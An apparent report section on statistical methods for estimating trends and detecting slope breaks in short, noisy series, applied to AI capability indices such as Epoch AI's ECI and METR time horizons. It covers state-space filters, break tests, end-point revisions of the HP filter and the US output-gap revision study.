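Stock and Watson's remedy uses a test of whether the trend is constant. One such test tries every allowed break date, computes an F statistic for how much a break there would improve the fit, and keeps the largest. The more the trend moves, the larger this maximum tends to be. Simulations give the median maximum for each amount of movement, and the estimate is the amount whose median equals the observed maximum. In their example, a maximum of 5.0 lies between the medians for movements of 4 and 5, which gives an estimate of about 4.2. With twenty observations, this would mean a typical trend step of 0.21 times the noise.

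If the true movement isn't zero, the resulting estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. The estimate can still be zero, as the table shows, and it can also be much too high. For large movements, it is less precise than the better version of maximum likelihood. In the software forum post *Stock and Watson JASA 1998 (Median Unbiased Estimator)*, Tom Doan warns of considerable simulation error in the original lookup table and supplies one based on more runs.

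In US data on output per person from 1947 to 1995, the choice of estimator changed the conclusion about trend growth. Maximum likelihood with an estimated starting level put the variance of changes in trend growth at zero, which meant constant growth of 1.8% a year. The largest of the median-unbiased estimates implied that trend growth had fallen from 2.25% in the 1950s to 1.36% in the early 1990s. None of six tests rejected constant trend growth at the 10% level, and the 90% interval for the typical quarterly change in trend growth ran from zero to 0.62 percentage points. Stock and Watson could not tell whether trend growth had changed, even with 195 quarters of data, ten times as many observations as most AI series have.

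### Priors on the variances

Bayesian structural time series models build a trend from the same levels and slopes but give each variance a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before the data are considered. A simulation then draws many combinations of variances and trends in proportion to their probability given the prior and the data. The final estimate averages over these draws, so the margin of error for the slope accounts for the possibility that the slope has changed, even if a constant slope fits best.

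An inverse-gamma prior, a traditional choice for variances, gives no probability to zero and can make the model estimate movement in a trend that has none. A half-normal prior on the standard deviation allows values close to zero. With twenty observations, either prior may influence the estimate more than the data do.

An analyst can check a prior on the slope's monthly change by working out the change it implies over a year. If the slope, measured in points per month, typically changes by 0.1 each month, it will have shifted by about 0.35 after a year. If it typically changes by 0.5, it will have shifted by about 1.7. If an index rises by one point a month and the analyst doubts that its pace could double within a year, a prior centred on 0.5 is too loose. Honest reporting includes the results under several priors.

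*An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (2017) instead rewrites the problem as a least-squares regression. According to the paper, this reproduces the smoothed Kalman estimate with a negligible risk of a false zero. The method also allows shocks that are not normally distributed, which matters for breaks because assuming normal shocks, like using the HP filter's squared penalty, spreads an abrupt change over several dates.

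### Uneven dates and known measurement errors

State-space models handle irregular release dates by letting uncertainty grow with the gap between releases. *Gaussian Process Kernels for Popular State-Space Time Series Models* (2016) extends the local level model to arbitrary intervals. The change in the trend over a gap of length Δ has variance Δσ²_η, so a gap 22 times as long adds 22 times the variance. If the slope also changes, its shocks add variance to the level in proportion to the cube of the gap. When two AI models are released on the same day, the filter corrects its estimate twice without a prediction step in between.

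The paper mainly discusses how these models are also Gaussian processes, in which the values at any set of dates have a joint normal distribution. The analyst specifies a Gaussian process by the covariance between the values at each pair of dates, which in the local level model is a constant plus σ²_η times the earlier date.

When measurement errors are known, the model can account for them in the gain. *Statistical Foundations for a Google Play User-Review Sentiment Index* (2026) applies the local level model with a separate error variance R(t) for each observation. The gain is then the forecast variance divided by the sum of the forecast variance and R(t), so an imprecise observation moves the trend less.

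Three ECI scores from Epoch AI's table illustrate both adjustments. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.67 in December 2024, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.63 104 days later, and OpenAI's o3 scored 147.06 16 days after that. If the errors are roughly normal, dividing the width of each 90% interval by 3.29 gives standard errors of 0.85, 1.42 and 0.96. Suppose that the trend rises 14 points a year, Epoch AI's figure for this period, and that random steps in its level add a variance of 4 per year.

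Starting from o1's score, the forecast for Gemini's release date is 146.66. The variance of the forecast error grows from 0.72 to 1.86 between the two releases. Gemini's score has an error variance of 2.02, so the gain is 0.48 and the estimate falls to 145.68. The gain would have been 0.67 if Gemini's score had been as precise as o3's. The 16 days between Gemini and o3 add only 0.18 to the variance. The forecast for o3's release date is 146.30, the gain is 0.55, and the estimate rises to 146.72.

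This calculation understates the uncertainty for two reasons. It treats the errors as independent, although Epoch AI estimates all the scores together. It also assumes that all scatter comes from measurement error, although a model's true capability can also be above or below the trend. Adding an extra variance to every R(t) would account for this second source of scatter, but the analyst would have to estimate that variance from the same few points.

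*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. If repeated runs of a model on a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Repeated runs therefore contain less information than the same number of independent runs, and error variances for time horizons would be too small if they assumed independence.

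### Counts

For incident counts, only the observation equation changes. The count follows a Poisson distribution with mean exp(τ(t)), where the trend τ still takes random steps. The Kalman update is no longer exact, because the distribution of the trend given a count is not normal, so analysts use an approximation or simulation.

The gain is higher when the expected count is larger, because the logarithm of a Poisson count has a noise variance of about one divided by the expected count. For example, if the forecast of the logged trend has an error variance of 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 20%, the gain is about 0.39 when the expected count is 16 and about 0.94 when it is 400.

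The negative binomial distribution allows for clustered incidents with a variance of m + m²/k, where m is the expected count and a smaller k means more clustering. With k = 8, the two gains fall to about 0.18 and 0.24. Large counts then no longer guarantee a precise trend estimate, and the result depends heavily on k. It is hard to estimate k from a short series because a run of high counts could come from clustering or from a rise in the trend.

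### State-space fits to AI data

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a state-space or Gaussian-process fit to AI benchmark scores or time horizons, although one may exist for chatbot ratings based on head-to-head comparisons. Researchers usually estimate each AI model's capability first, then fit a trend to the estimates. Ho and colleagues estimate the scores behind the ECI without using any information about time, and Nguyen and Fithian's model of time horizons doesn't use release dates. Epoch AI then compares a few fixed curves by how well they predict data left out of the fit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes Bayesian models as an option that has not been explored thoroughly and is fairly unlikely to move the horizons outside the existing intervals.

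*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) uses a Bayesian analysis that is the closest to a state-space model. It estimates task difficulty, each AI model's ability and the trend in ability together, so the uncertainty in the trend includes the uncertainty about ability. A task's difficulty depends on the time a human needs plus a random departure, and a typical departure makes the task as hard as one that takes 4.7 times as long. An AI model's ability is a function of its release date plus a random effect for that model.

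Moss tried a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four predicted success on the tasks with the same average squared error, 0.067, but their forecasts differed widely. The 95% interval for the date when the time horizon reaches 125 years ran from June 2031 to October 2033 with the straight line and from July 2028 to March 2032 with the quadratic.

Each curve in this analysis has a fixed shape, and the random effect for one AI model has no influence on the next. The straight-line version is in effect a local linear trend model with both trend variances set to zero in advance. Moss's result suggests that estimating those variances from the data would tell us little. If a straight line and a bending curve fit equally well, the data contain little information about whether the slope has changed, and maximum likelihood then tends to give a variance estimate of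 zero.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index* (2026) comes closer to a filter, though it doesn't specify a model. It averages the best benchmark scores in seven domains and smooths the result exponentially with a weight of 0.5. A local level filter has a steady gain of 0.5 when q = 0.5, so this weight implies that the variance of the trend's steps is half that of the noise. At the end of 2024 the raw index was 0.748 and the smoothed index was 0.741, because one-sided smoothing usually lags behind a rising series.

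A model from education research could be adapted to estimate AI capability trends. *Dynamic Bayesian Item Response Model with Decomposition (D-BIRD)* (2025) estimates students' abilities from right and wrong answers. It models each ability as the sum of a trend shared by the whole cohort and the student's own deviation, both of which follow random walks. An AI version could keep the shared trend, but a released AI model doesn't usually learn between tests as a student does, so the individual random walks would have to describe companies or product lines. This version would use all task results and release dates together. More tasks would make the estimate of each AI model's ability more precise, but they would not add release dates, so the variance of the trend's movements would still be estimated from at most a few dozen releases.

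## How can a break be found in a short series?

The state-space models let the slope change a little at every date. An analyst who suspects that the slope changed only once can look for that single change instead, which leaves fewer quantities to estimate from the same few observations.

### A penalty that keeps kinks sharp

Because the HP filter squares each change in slope, it spreads a sudden bend over many dates. In the earlier example (1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10), the HP trend with λ = 1 turns the single bend at the fourth value into five smaller ones, of 0.08, 0.23, 0.38, 0.23 and 0.08. As a result, the HP filter tends to flag several points around the true one, as Liu (2025) describes in *Multiple change point detection based on Hodrick-Prescott and l1 filtering method*.

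Kim, Koh and colleagues (2009), in *ℓ1 Trend Filtering*, replaced the squares with absolute values. Their trend minimises

½ Σ [y(t) − τ(t)]² + λ Σ |τ(t+1) − 2τ(t) + τ(t−1)|

Removing a small bend hardly lowers the HP filter's penalty, so small bends remain everywhere. The absolute penalty adds λ per unit of bend, however small the bend is, so a bend remains only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. Most second differences are then exactly zero, and the trend consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks.

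In the example, the ℓ1 trend has one kink, at the correct date, for every λ below 1.86. At 1.86 and above, it is the least-squares line, whereas the HP trend becomes straight only as λ goes to infinity. But the penalty shrinks the kink. With λ = 1, the fitted slopes are 1.27 and 1.73, a ratio of 1.36 when the true ratio is 2. An analyst who needs the size of the change can take the date from the ℓ1 trend and then fit lines without a penalty.

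A break near the end of a series is harder to place than the mid-series break in this example. In a series of twenty noiseless observations whose slope changes at the sixteenth, the first kink to appear as λ falls from a high value is at the thirteenth, three steps too early. No positive λ gives a single kink at the sixteenth. The penalty depends only on the size of a kink, and an earlier kink of the same size changes more of the fitted trend, so it can remove more misfit for the same penalty.

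The number of kinks also depends on λ. Kim and colleagues simulated a series of 1,000 points with eight slope changes. Their filter found seven kinks with λ = 5,000 and four with λ = 35,000. They also applied it to 2,000 daily values of the S&P 500 stock index, whose true trend is unknown, and did not claim that the ℓ1 trend was better than an HP trend with the same fit. They recommend the ℓ1 filter to people who already believe the trend consists of straight pieces.

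### Lines that join and lines that may jump

Segmented regression fits straight lines to the series, allowing the trend to jump by c and change slope by d at date T. Setting c to zero makes the lines join. The analyst fits the model by least squares for every allowed T and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Epidemiologists call the joined version joinpoint regression and use it for disease rates, as in *Trend of hand, foot, and mouth disease from 2010 to 2021*.

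A joined model can mistake a level shift for a slope change. Suppose a series has risen by 1 per step along a known line, then jumps by 3 and continues at its old slope. The next four readings all lie 3 above the old line. A joined fit with its kink at the last reading before the jump has to explain them with a line that starts on the old one, and the least-squares change in slope is

(1·3 + 2·3 + 3·3 + 4·3) / (1² + 2² + 3² + 4²) = 30/30 = 1

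The joined model therefore estimates a doubled slope even though the growth rate never changed. A revised task suite or an unusually strong release could cause such a jump in an AI series. Allowing for a jump removes the error, but the new slope is then estimated only from the observations after the break.

### How soon a doubled slope can be detected

A least-squares slope has variance σ²/Σ(t − t̄)², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and t̄ the average date. For m equally spaced points, the sum in the denominator is m(m² − 1)/12, so the variance of the slope is

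12σ² / (m(m² − 1))

The slope's standard error is about 0.45σ per step for m = 4 points, 0.15σ for m = 8 and 0.08σ for m = 12. Going from 4 to 12 points makes the slope more than five times as precise, because the points also cover a longer period.

To detect a change, the analyst has to compare the new slope with the old one, and both are uncertain. The table assumes twelve observations before the break, a known break date, a known σ and independent errors. Power is the probability that a test detects a break that occurred. The test here is two-sided at the 5% level.

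| Observations after the break | Standard error of the change in slope | Change needed for 80% power | Power for a change of 0.5σ, jump allowed | Power for a change of 0.5σ, lines must join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.45σ | 1.27σ | 20% | 39% |
| 8 | 0.18σ | 0.49σ | 81% | 88% |
| 12 | 0.12σ | 0.33σ | 99% | 99% |

Suppose an index rises by one point a month, with noise that has a standard deviation (σ) of two points. If the slope doubles, the index rises by an extra 0.5σ each month. Four months after the change, the test has a 20% chance of detecting it, or 39% if the analyst can rule out a jump. The chance reaches 80% after about eight months, or about twelve if the noise is three points. Failing to detect a change in the first few months is therefore almost no evidence that the pace is unchanged.

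Significant results at this stage are also misleading because they overstate the speed-up. After four months, with noise of two points, the standard error of the change is 0.91 points a month, so only estimates above 1.78 are significant. The true change is 1 point a month, so any speed-up that passes the test is overstated by at least 78%.

A large enough change shows up after only a few observations. *The performance of interrupted time series designs with a limited number of time points*, a simulation study of learning losses during school closures, rejects the idea that such an analysis always needs many observations. (An interrupted time series is a segmented regression whose break date is known, such as the start of a policy.) In the table, too, four observations are enough when the slope changes by 1.27σ per step. But a doubling of the slope is that large only if the old trend already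 rose by more than the noise at every step.

### Testing at a known date

The Chow test compares one line through the whole series with separate lines before and after a date fixed in advance. If S₀ is the sum of squared residuals from the single line, S₁ the total from the two lines, n the number of observations and k the number of coefficients per line, the statistic is

F = [(S₀ − S₁)/k] / [S₁/(n − 2k)]

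For straight lines, k is 2. If there is no break and the errors are independent and normal with constant variance, F follows a standard distribution. With twenty observations, a value above 3.63 is significant at the 5% level.

The date to test for a break has to come from outside the series, for instance from a change in how companies train their models. An analyst who sees an upturn in a chart and then tests for a break where it begins has already searched the data by eye, which is one reason the choice of break date matters for Anthropic's index. Even a date with good independent justification can mislead, because a significant result may reflect a change at some other date, as Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*. For example, a test at the release of a famous model may pick up an acceleration that began two releases earlier.

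### Testing at an unknown date

The sup-F test searches all allowed break dates and uses the largest F statistic. Stock and Watson base their estimator on the same maximum. In *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, Casini and Perron (2018) trace the idea to Richard Quandt in 1960 and the general theory to Donald Andrews in 1993.

When an analyst tests many dates for a break, the largest statistic is often high by chance. If the analyst ran ten independent tests at the 5% level on a series without a break, at least one would be significant 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the actual false-positive rate is lower, but it is still far above 5%. For a shift in the mean of a long series, with the first and last 15% of dates excluded, the correct 5% threshold for the largest statistic is about 8.7, compared with 3.84 for a test at a known date. Using 3.84 would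 produce a false break in roughly a third of stable series.

The higher threshold makes real breaks harder to find. In *Testing for Structural Breaks at Unknown Time*, El-Shagi and Giesen (2010) simulated 10,000 series for each size of break, each with 100 observations and a break in the middle. They chose sizes that a t-test would detect about half the time if the date were known. The best tests for an unknown date found fewer than 40% of the breaks. A version of the sup test did worse because it was too strict, reporting false breaks at only about two thirds of the intended rate. The simulated series were five times as long as most AI series, and their breaks were in the middle, where they are easiest to find.

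### Why the tests exclude the end of the series

The usual rule, called trimming, requires each segment to contain at least 15% of the observations. With twenty observations, the new trend must have lasted for at least three. Without trimming, the search would include a final segment of two observations, which a line always fits exactly, so the fit would improve whether or not anything had changed. Slightly longer segments have almost the same problem, so the maximum would often come from the edges of the series.

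Trimming rules out the latest possible breaks, which matter most to people who follow AI capability. A break in the excluded zone can still raise the statistic, but the test then dates it too early. Hidalgo and Seo, in *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample*, developed a test that allows a break anywhere. Casini and Perron note that tests without trimming usually perform poorly in finite samples, and that Hidalgo and Seo limit their results to one form of the test to avoid too many false breaks. No test can make up for a lack of observations after the break. With three points, the standard error of the new slope is 0.71σ per step.

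### Several breaks

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. Their method finds the set of dates that minimises the sum of squared residuals. A series of twenty observations has only 210 possible segments, so a program can fit a line to each and then find the best combination without trying every set of dates.

A sequence of tests determines the number of breaks. The first compares no breaks with one or more, up to a maximum of usually five. If it rejects the hypothesis of no breaks, the next compares one break with two, and so on until a test fails to reject. Casini and Perron recommend this first test because starting with a test for exactly one break can stop the sequence too early. For example, a temporary acceleration has two breaks with the same slope before and after, and a single break may fit it badly. Each test adds a chance of error, so Boldea and Hall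 suggest a 1% level for each of five tests to keep the overall level at 5%.

Casini and Perron cite a 2017 result that finding the largest break first and then looking for the next one fails for breaks in a linear trend, although it gives the right dates in many other models. An analyst therefore has to search for all the breaks in a linear trend together. They also report that as a series grows, the error in an estimated break date shrinks only as a share of the series' length. The estimate does not converge to the true date, so even in a long series it may be off by several observations.

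In practice, a series of twenty observations can support very few breaks. Five breaks would divide it into six segments of three or four points each, and fitting a line to every segment would require estimating twelve coefficients as well as the five break dates.

### Choosing the number of breaks with BIC

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) can replace the sequence of tests. The analyst fits the model with zero, one, two or more breaks and keeps the version with the smallest

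ln(S/n) + (p/n) ln n

where S is the sum of squared residuals and p the number of parameters. With joined lines, each break adds two parameters, its date and its change in slope. With twenty observations, one break then has to reduce the sum of squares by 26% to be worth including.

Many researchers consider this penalty too weak, because a search over dates can fit noise more easily than one ordinary coefficient. *The workforce trends of physician assistants in Iowa (1995-2015)* therefore used a version that counts three parameters per break, and required at least three annual observations between breaks and at either end. This version requires a reduction of 36% with 20 observations and 8% with 200.

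Evidence is mixed on whether BIC or sequential testing works better. In simulations that Boldea and Hall review, sequential tests beat the older criteria, but a criterion with a larger penalty beat sequential tests when the errors were correlated.

The software may also allow more breaks than the data can support. The US National Cancer Institute's Joinpoint program allows one break for 7 to 11 observations, two for 12 to 16 and three for 17 or more, according to *Trends and impact of government prevention policies on pulmonary tuberculosis notification*. Under that rule, the 18 ECI records could have three breaks, leaving about four or five observations for each slope.

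### Bayesian change-point models

A Bayesian change-point model puts a prior on the number, dates and sizes of breaks and updates it with the observations. The result is a probability distribution over possible sets of breaks, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one date and treat it as certain.

The index from the first example had risen by one point a month to 106 in month 6, with noise of three points. Suppose months 7 to 10 read 110, 113, 115 and 116. The candidate explanations are an unchanged trend, a level shift of 3 points, and a slope change from 1 to 4 points a month. If their prior probabilities are 80%, 10% and 10%, the four readings raise the probability of a level shift to 75% and that of a slope change to 20%. If the priors are 98%, 1% and 1%, the probabilities after the same readings are 42% for the unchanged trend, 46% for the level shift and 12% for the slope change. A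 full model would also average over the unknown date and size of the break, which would spread the probability further.

The Bayesian method does not require excluding dates near the ends of the series. The analyst can assign a prior probability to a break at any date, including the latest, but soon after a possible break, its posterior probability depends largely on the prior.

### How correlated errors imitate breaks

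Joinpoint regression and the Chow test normally assume independent errors. If errors are autocorrelated, with each resembling the one before, several readings in a row can drift away from a stable trend, and a straight line fitted to them has a different slope from that trend. In an AI series, related models from one company can share a strength on particular benchmarks, so neighbouring scores may all be too high.

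In a common model, each error equals ρ times the previous one plus a new independent shock. With twenty observations, a possible break in the middle and ρ = 0.5, the true standard error of the change in slope is about 1.5 times what the formula for independent errors gives. A test at the 5% level that uses this formula finds a false break in about 19% of stable series, even if the analyst knows the noise variance exactly.

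Correcting for this is difficult in a short series because the analyst has to estimate ρ from the same few residuals. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, compared methods on 10,000 simulated series for each of 800 scenarios. The series had 6 to 100 points, a known break at the midpoint and values of ρ from 0 to 0.8. Every method estimated the changes in level and slope correctly on average but underestimated ρ, so the standard errors were too small and the 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. The Durbin-Watson test, a standard check for autocorrelation, worked badly unless the series was long and ρ was large. For series with fewer than twelve points, Turner and colleagues preferred ordinary least squares, which doesn't correct for autocorrelation.

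Published power figures can be too optimistic for the same reason. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, simulated series of 10 to 100 periods with a known break date, using 10,000 runs per scenario. With ρ = 0.5 and a break at the midpoint, twenty periods gave 80% power to detect what Linden calls a 50% increase in trend. In this case the slope rose from zero to 0.5 standard deviations of the random shocks per period, which is different from a slope becoming 1.5 times as steep.

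Even that seems too favourable. The correct standard error of the change in slope in this design is about 0.27, so a test with the right rate of false alarms would need a change of about 0.75. Linden used Newey-West standard errors, a common correction for autocorrelation. These are probably too small here, as Turner and colleagues found for short series generally, which makes both real and false breaks more likely to look significant. Linden also found that results for ten periods were unreliable.

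Changes in the noise level cause a similar problem. O'Reilly and Whelan's *Testing Parameter Stability* found that sup-F tests report too many breaks when the explanatory variables are highly persistent or the error variance changes. El-Shagi and Giesen's sup test reported too few, but on data with independent errors and constant variance. AI series are closer to the first case, because measurement precision varies widely between models and the errors are correlated.

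### Critical values from simulation

Tables of critical values apply to long series, so an analyst with a short one can simulate new values. Boldea and Hall recommend this even where tables exist. Their procedure, a wild bootstrap, starts by fitting a line with no break. The analyst multiplies each residual by a random number with mean zero and variance one, for example +1 or −1 with equal probability, and adds the results back to the fitted line. This produces an artificial series, for which the analyst computes sup-F. After 400 or 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial series with a larger sup-F than the real one. Each repetition includes the search over break dates, so the p-value accounts for it. Each residual stays at its own date, which preserves differences in precision between observations.

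However, the random signs destroy any correlation between neighbouring errors. Boldea and Hall expect that resampling whole blocks of residuals would preserve it, but they note that nobody has proved that this works for tests of several breaks. Twenty observations would also provide only five separate blocks of four.

Antoshin, Berg and Souto (2008), in *Testing for Structural Breaks in Small Samples*, also computed critical values by simulation for each sample. Their version of the Bai-Perron method did substantially better than the original for most kinds of series, in samples as small as 50. That is still more than twice the length of the AI series, so the result can't be assumed to hold there.

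The analyst can also simulate series with the same release dates and noise as the real one, some with a break and some without, and count how often a method detects a break when there is one and when there is none. Epoch AI ran this kind of experiment on synthetic data for the ECI. The result depends on the assumed noise, so a useful simulation includes correlated errors. It also includes several break dates, some of them close to the end of the series.

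## How reliable is the estimate at the end of the series?

Break tests usually leave out the last few dates of a series, but a trend filter gives a value for every date, including the latest. People use the latest value to judge the current pace of AI progress, but it is also the value that changes the most as later data are added.

### Why the weights become lopsided

In the middle of a series, a symmetric filter gives equal weight to the observations before and after a date. At the end there are no later observations, so the filter shifts their weight to the most recent ones. The last observation therefore affects its own trend value much more than an observation in the middle affects its own.

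The HP filter, which balances closeness of fit against bending, is simple enough to work out in full for three observations. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Successive one-sided Hodrick-Prescott filter with incremental filtering algorithm*, give the weights for any λ. With λ = 1, the trend values at the second and third dates are

τ(2) = (2/7) y(1) + (3/7) y(2) + (2/7) y(3)
τ(3) = −(1/7) y(1) + (2/7) y(2) + (6/7) y(3)

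The middle observation has a weight of 3/7 in its own trend value, and the last has 6/7. A 7-point measurement error would therefore move the trend value by 3 points in the middle of the series and by 6 at the end.

The formulas for these two weights are (2λ + 1)/(6λ + 1) and (5λ + 1)/(6λ + 1). As λ grows, they approach 1/3 and 5/6, the leverages of a straight line fitted to three points. An observation's leverage is how much the fitted value at its date moves when the observation moves by one. Even with the stiffest trend, then, the fitted value at the end depends more on its own observation than the fitted value in the middle does, and the same is true of longer series.

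| Series and trend | Own weight in the middle | Own weight at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Three observations, HP with λ = 1 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Three observations, straight line | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Long series, HP with λ = 6.25 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Long series, HP with λ = 1600 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Twenty observations, straight line | 0.05 | 0.19 |

Estimates near the end of the series are also affected, not just the last one. *Reducing the Excess Variability of the Hodrick-Prescott Filter by Flexible Penalization* (Blöchl, 2014) compares how strongly the filter damps fast and slow waves at each date with how strongly it damps them in the middle of the series. With λ = 1600, the damping differs from the middle at the ten or eleven dates nearest each end, whether the series has 50 observations or 200. With λ = 10, it differs at only about three dates at each end, but the difference at the last date is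 larger. By this measure, every estimate in a series of twenty observations smoothed with λ = 1600 is subject to these end effects.

### Three sources of revision

When a fourth observation arrives, the weights for the third date change to

τ(3) = (1/33) y(1) + (8/33) y(2) + (14/33) y(3) + (10/33) y(4)

When a fourth reading arrives, the third reading's weight in the trend estimate for its own date falls by about half, from 6/7 to 14/33. Suppose the first three readings are 10, 12 and 17, which give a trend estimate of 16.6 for the third date. That estimate falls to 15.3 if the next reading is 16 and rises to 17.1 if it is 22.

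Only a fourth reading of 20.3 would leave the estimate unchanged. That value lies on the straight line through the last two trend values, 12.9 and 16.6. It therefore adds nothing to the misfit or the bending, and the old trend still minimises the total. This means the end-point estimate already includes a forecast that the trend will continue at its latest slope.

Revisions to the trend come from new data, corrected data and re-estimated parameters. Corrections include METR's fix to its curve fitting and late reports that raise the latest AI incident counts. An HP filter with a fixed λ has no parameters to re-estimate, but an analyst who fits a state-space model or a segmented regression re-estimates the variances or the break date after each new observation, which can change the trend at every past date. One new AI model can cause all three kinds of revision in the ECI. It may add a frontier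 record, its benchmark results may shift the scores of older models, and the analyst may then find a different break date.

### Re-running the filter on shorter series

A pseudo-real-time test measures how much early estimates change as later observations are added. The analyst cuts the series off at an early date, runs the filter and records the estimate for the last date, then adds the next observation and repeats until the series is complete. The analyst then compares each recorded estimate with the final one for the same date.

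A small revision does not prove that the first estimate had a small error. In the noiseless series from the discussion of smoothing filters (1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10), the slope changes from 1 to 2 after the fourth value. With λ = 1, the HP filter estimates the slope between the fourth and fifth dates as 1.48 from the first five values, 1.67 from the first six and 1.69 from all seven. The total revision is only 0.21, although the first estimate was 0.52 below the true slope. The final estimate is still too low because the filter blurs the bend even when later values are included.

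The test is only "pseudo" real-time because it uses today's corrected data throughout. A full real-time test uses the data available at each date, which requires an archive of old editions, or vintages.

### How far estimates of the US output gap were revised

The standard study of this kind is *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2001), published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2002. The output gap is the percentage difference between an economy's output and its trend, and central banks use it to judge whether an economy is overheating. Orphanides and van Norden used eight methods to estimate the US gap in each of the 128 quarters from 1966 to 1997.

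For each quarter they made up to four estimates:

- The real-time estimate uses the data published at the time.
- The quasi-real estimate uses the data as published in 2000, but only up to that quarter.
- The quasi-final estimate, which only state-space models with estimated parameters need, takes its parameters from the whole sample but still runs the filter only up to that quarter.
- The final estimate uses the whole sample for everything.

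Going from the first to the second isolates the effect of corrected data, going from the second to the third isolates the effect of re-estimated parameters, and going from the third to the fourth isolates the effect of hindsight. The table gives the total revision for five of the eight methods. The typical revision is a root mean square, and the ratio is the typical revision divided by the standard deviation of the final gap.

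| Method | Correlation of real-time and final gaps | Typical revision, in points | Ratio to the final gap | Quarters with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP filter, λ = 1600 | 0.49 | 1.83 | 1.11 | 41% |
| Straight line | 0.89 | 5.12 | 1.32 | 49% |
| Line with a break in 1973 | 0.82 | 1.78 | 0.69 | 22% |
| Watson model (constant trend growth) | 0.89 | 2.78 | 1.17 | 42% |
| Harvey-Clark model (changing trend growth) | 0.77 | 1.82 | 0.84 | 34% |

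The HP filter's revisions were as large as the gap between output and trend that it was supposed to measure, and it put output on the wrong side of the trend in 41% of quarters. Better data would have helped little. Data corrections were typically 0.66 points, but without them the typical revision would have fallen only from 1.83 to 1.60 points.

The straight line failed for a different reason. US growth slowed after 1973, so each new year of data lowered the slope of the fitted line and raised the estimates of earlier gaps. The final estimates were on average 4.78 points higher than the real-time ones. The real-time gaps rose and fell at the right times, which explains the high correlation, but they were so low that they had the wrong sign half the time. At the low point of the 1975 recession, the real-time estimate showed a deep slump, while the final one put output roughly on its trend.

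The line with a break did best on most of these measures, but Orphanides and van Norden supplied the date of the break instead of estimating it. They report similar results when the break date was unknown. They also assumed that economists would have accepted a break at the end of 1973 only from 1977 onwards, because the evidence was too weak before then. Even this method therefore used one unbroken line for the first three years after the change.

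Revisions were largest when the economy was about to change direction. In the three quarters around each business-cycle peak, the HP estimate of the gap was later raised by 2.38 points on average, compared with 0.30 over the whole period. The real-time trend had risen too much with output during the boom, which made the estimated gap too low. The correlation between HP revisions in successive quarters was 0.93, so a poor estimate in one quarter was probably followed by one with a similar error in the next.

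The reported margins of error did not always reflect the size of these revisions. The Watson model's standard error implied typical revisions of 1.88 points, but the actual figure was 2.8. For the Harvey-Clark model, the implied figure was 1.75 and the actual figure was 1.82. The Watson model assumes that trend growth is constant, so its margin of error leaves out the error that a change of slope would cause. A model that allows the slope to change leaves out the same error if it estimates the variance of the slope as zero.

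The results of such tests depend on which edition of the estimates counts as final. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* re-examines a finding that the Federal Reserve's own estimates had become much more reliable since the mid-1990s. When the revisions that followed the global financial crisis are included, the improvement is much smaller, and revisions are still as large as the output gap itself. Two estimates made a few years apart can therefore agree and both be revised later.

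### Extending the series with forecasts

The end-point estimate already contains a forecast, so one remedy is to supply a better one. The analyst appends several forecasts to the series, runs the filter on the longer series and discards the trend values for the future dates. The latest real observation is then some way from the end. Hall and Thomson compared the HP weights at different dates with those in the middle of a long series, using λ = 1600. Adding eight quarters removes 78% of the difference at what was previously the last date.

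*On suboptimality of the Hodrick-Prescott filter at time series endpoints* (Mise, Kim and Newbold, 2005) provides a theoretical case for this remedy. According to Hall and Thomson, the paper considers two broad classes of series for which the HP filter is the best estimator in the middle of the series. At the end, the filter is best only when the noise is independent from one date to the next and the slope changes by independent random steps. For every other series in these classes, forecasts from the correct model improve the end-point estimate. But nobody knows the correct model for a real series, least of all just after a possible break.

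Hall and Thomson tested the remedy on New Zealand's output data as published at three dates, with 114, 79 and 84 quarters of data. They added eight quarters of forecasts, ran the HP filter and compared its last eight trend values with those it gave for the same quarters once data up to 2019 were available. Some were forecasts that the Reserve Bank, the Treasury and NZIER, a private institute, had published at the time. Others used only past data. The simplest of these extended the series at the median growth rate of the previous two years, and another came from ARIMA, a standard statistical method. The table shows the typical error of the trend as a percentage of output.

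| Forecasts appended | Data to Q3 2015, steady expansion | Data to Q4 2006, a year before a peak | Data to Q1 2008, a year before a trough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| Recent median growth | 0.11 | 0.23 | 1.30 |
| ARIMA model | 0.40 | 0.34 | 1.26 |
| Reserve Bank | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Treasury | 0.40 | 0.35 | none available |
| NZIER | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Hamilton's regression | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.87 |

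During the expansion, assuming that recent growth would continue reduced the error by 77%. In early 2008, when output had already begun to fall, the same assumption reduced it by only 26%. The Reserve Bank's forecasts halved it because its economists expected a recession, though a shorter one than New Zealand had. The results for 2006 were partly luck. No forecaster predicted the peak, but most forecasts were too low before it and too high after it, and these errors partly cancelled in the trend. Hamilton's regression gave the worst forecasts each time, and adding them to the series made the estimate less accurate.

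Three dates in one country are too few to rank the forecasters. The comparison also treats the later HP trend as the truth, so it shows which extension best predicts the filter's revisions.

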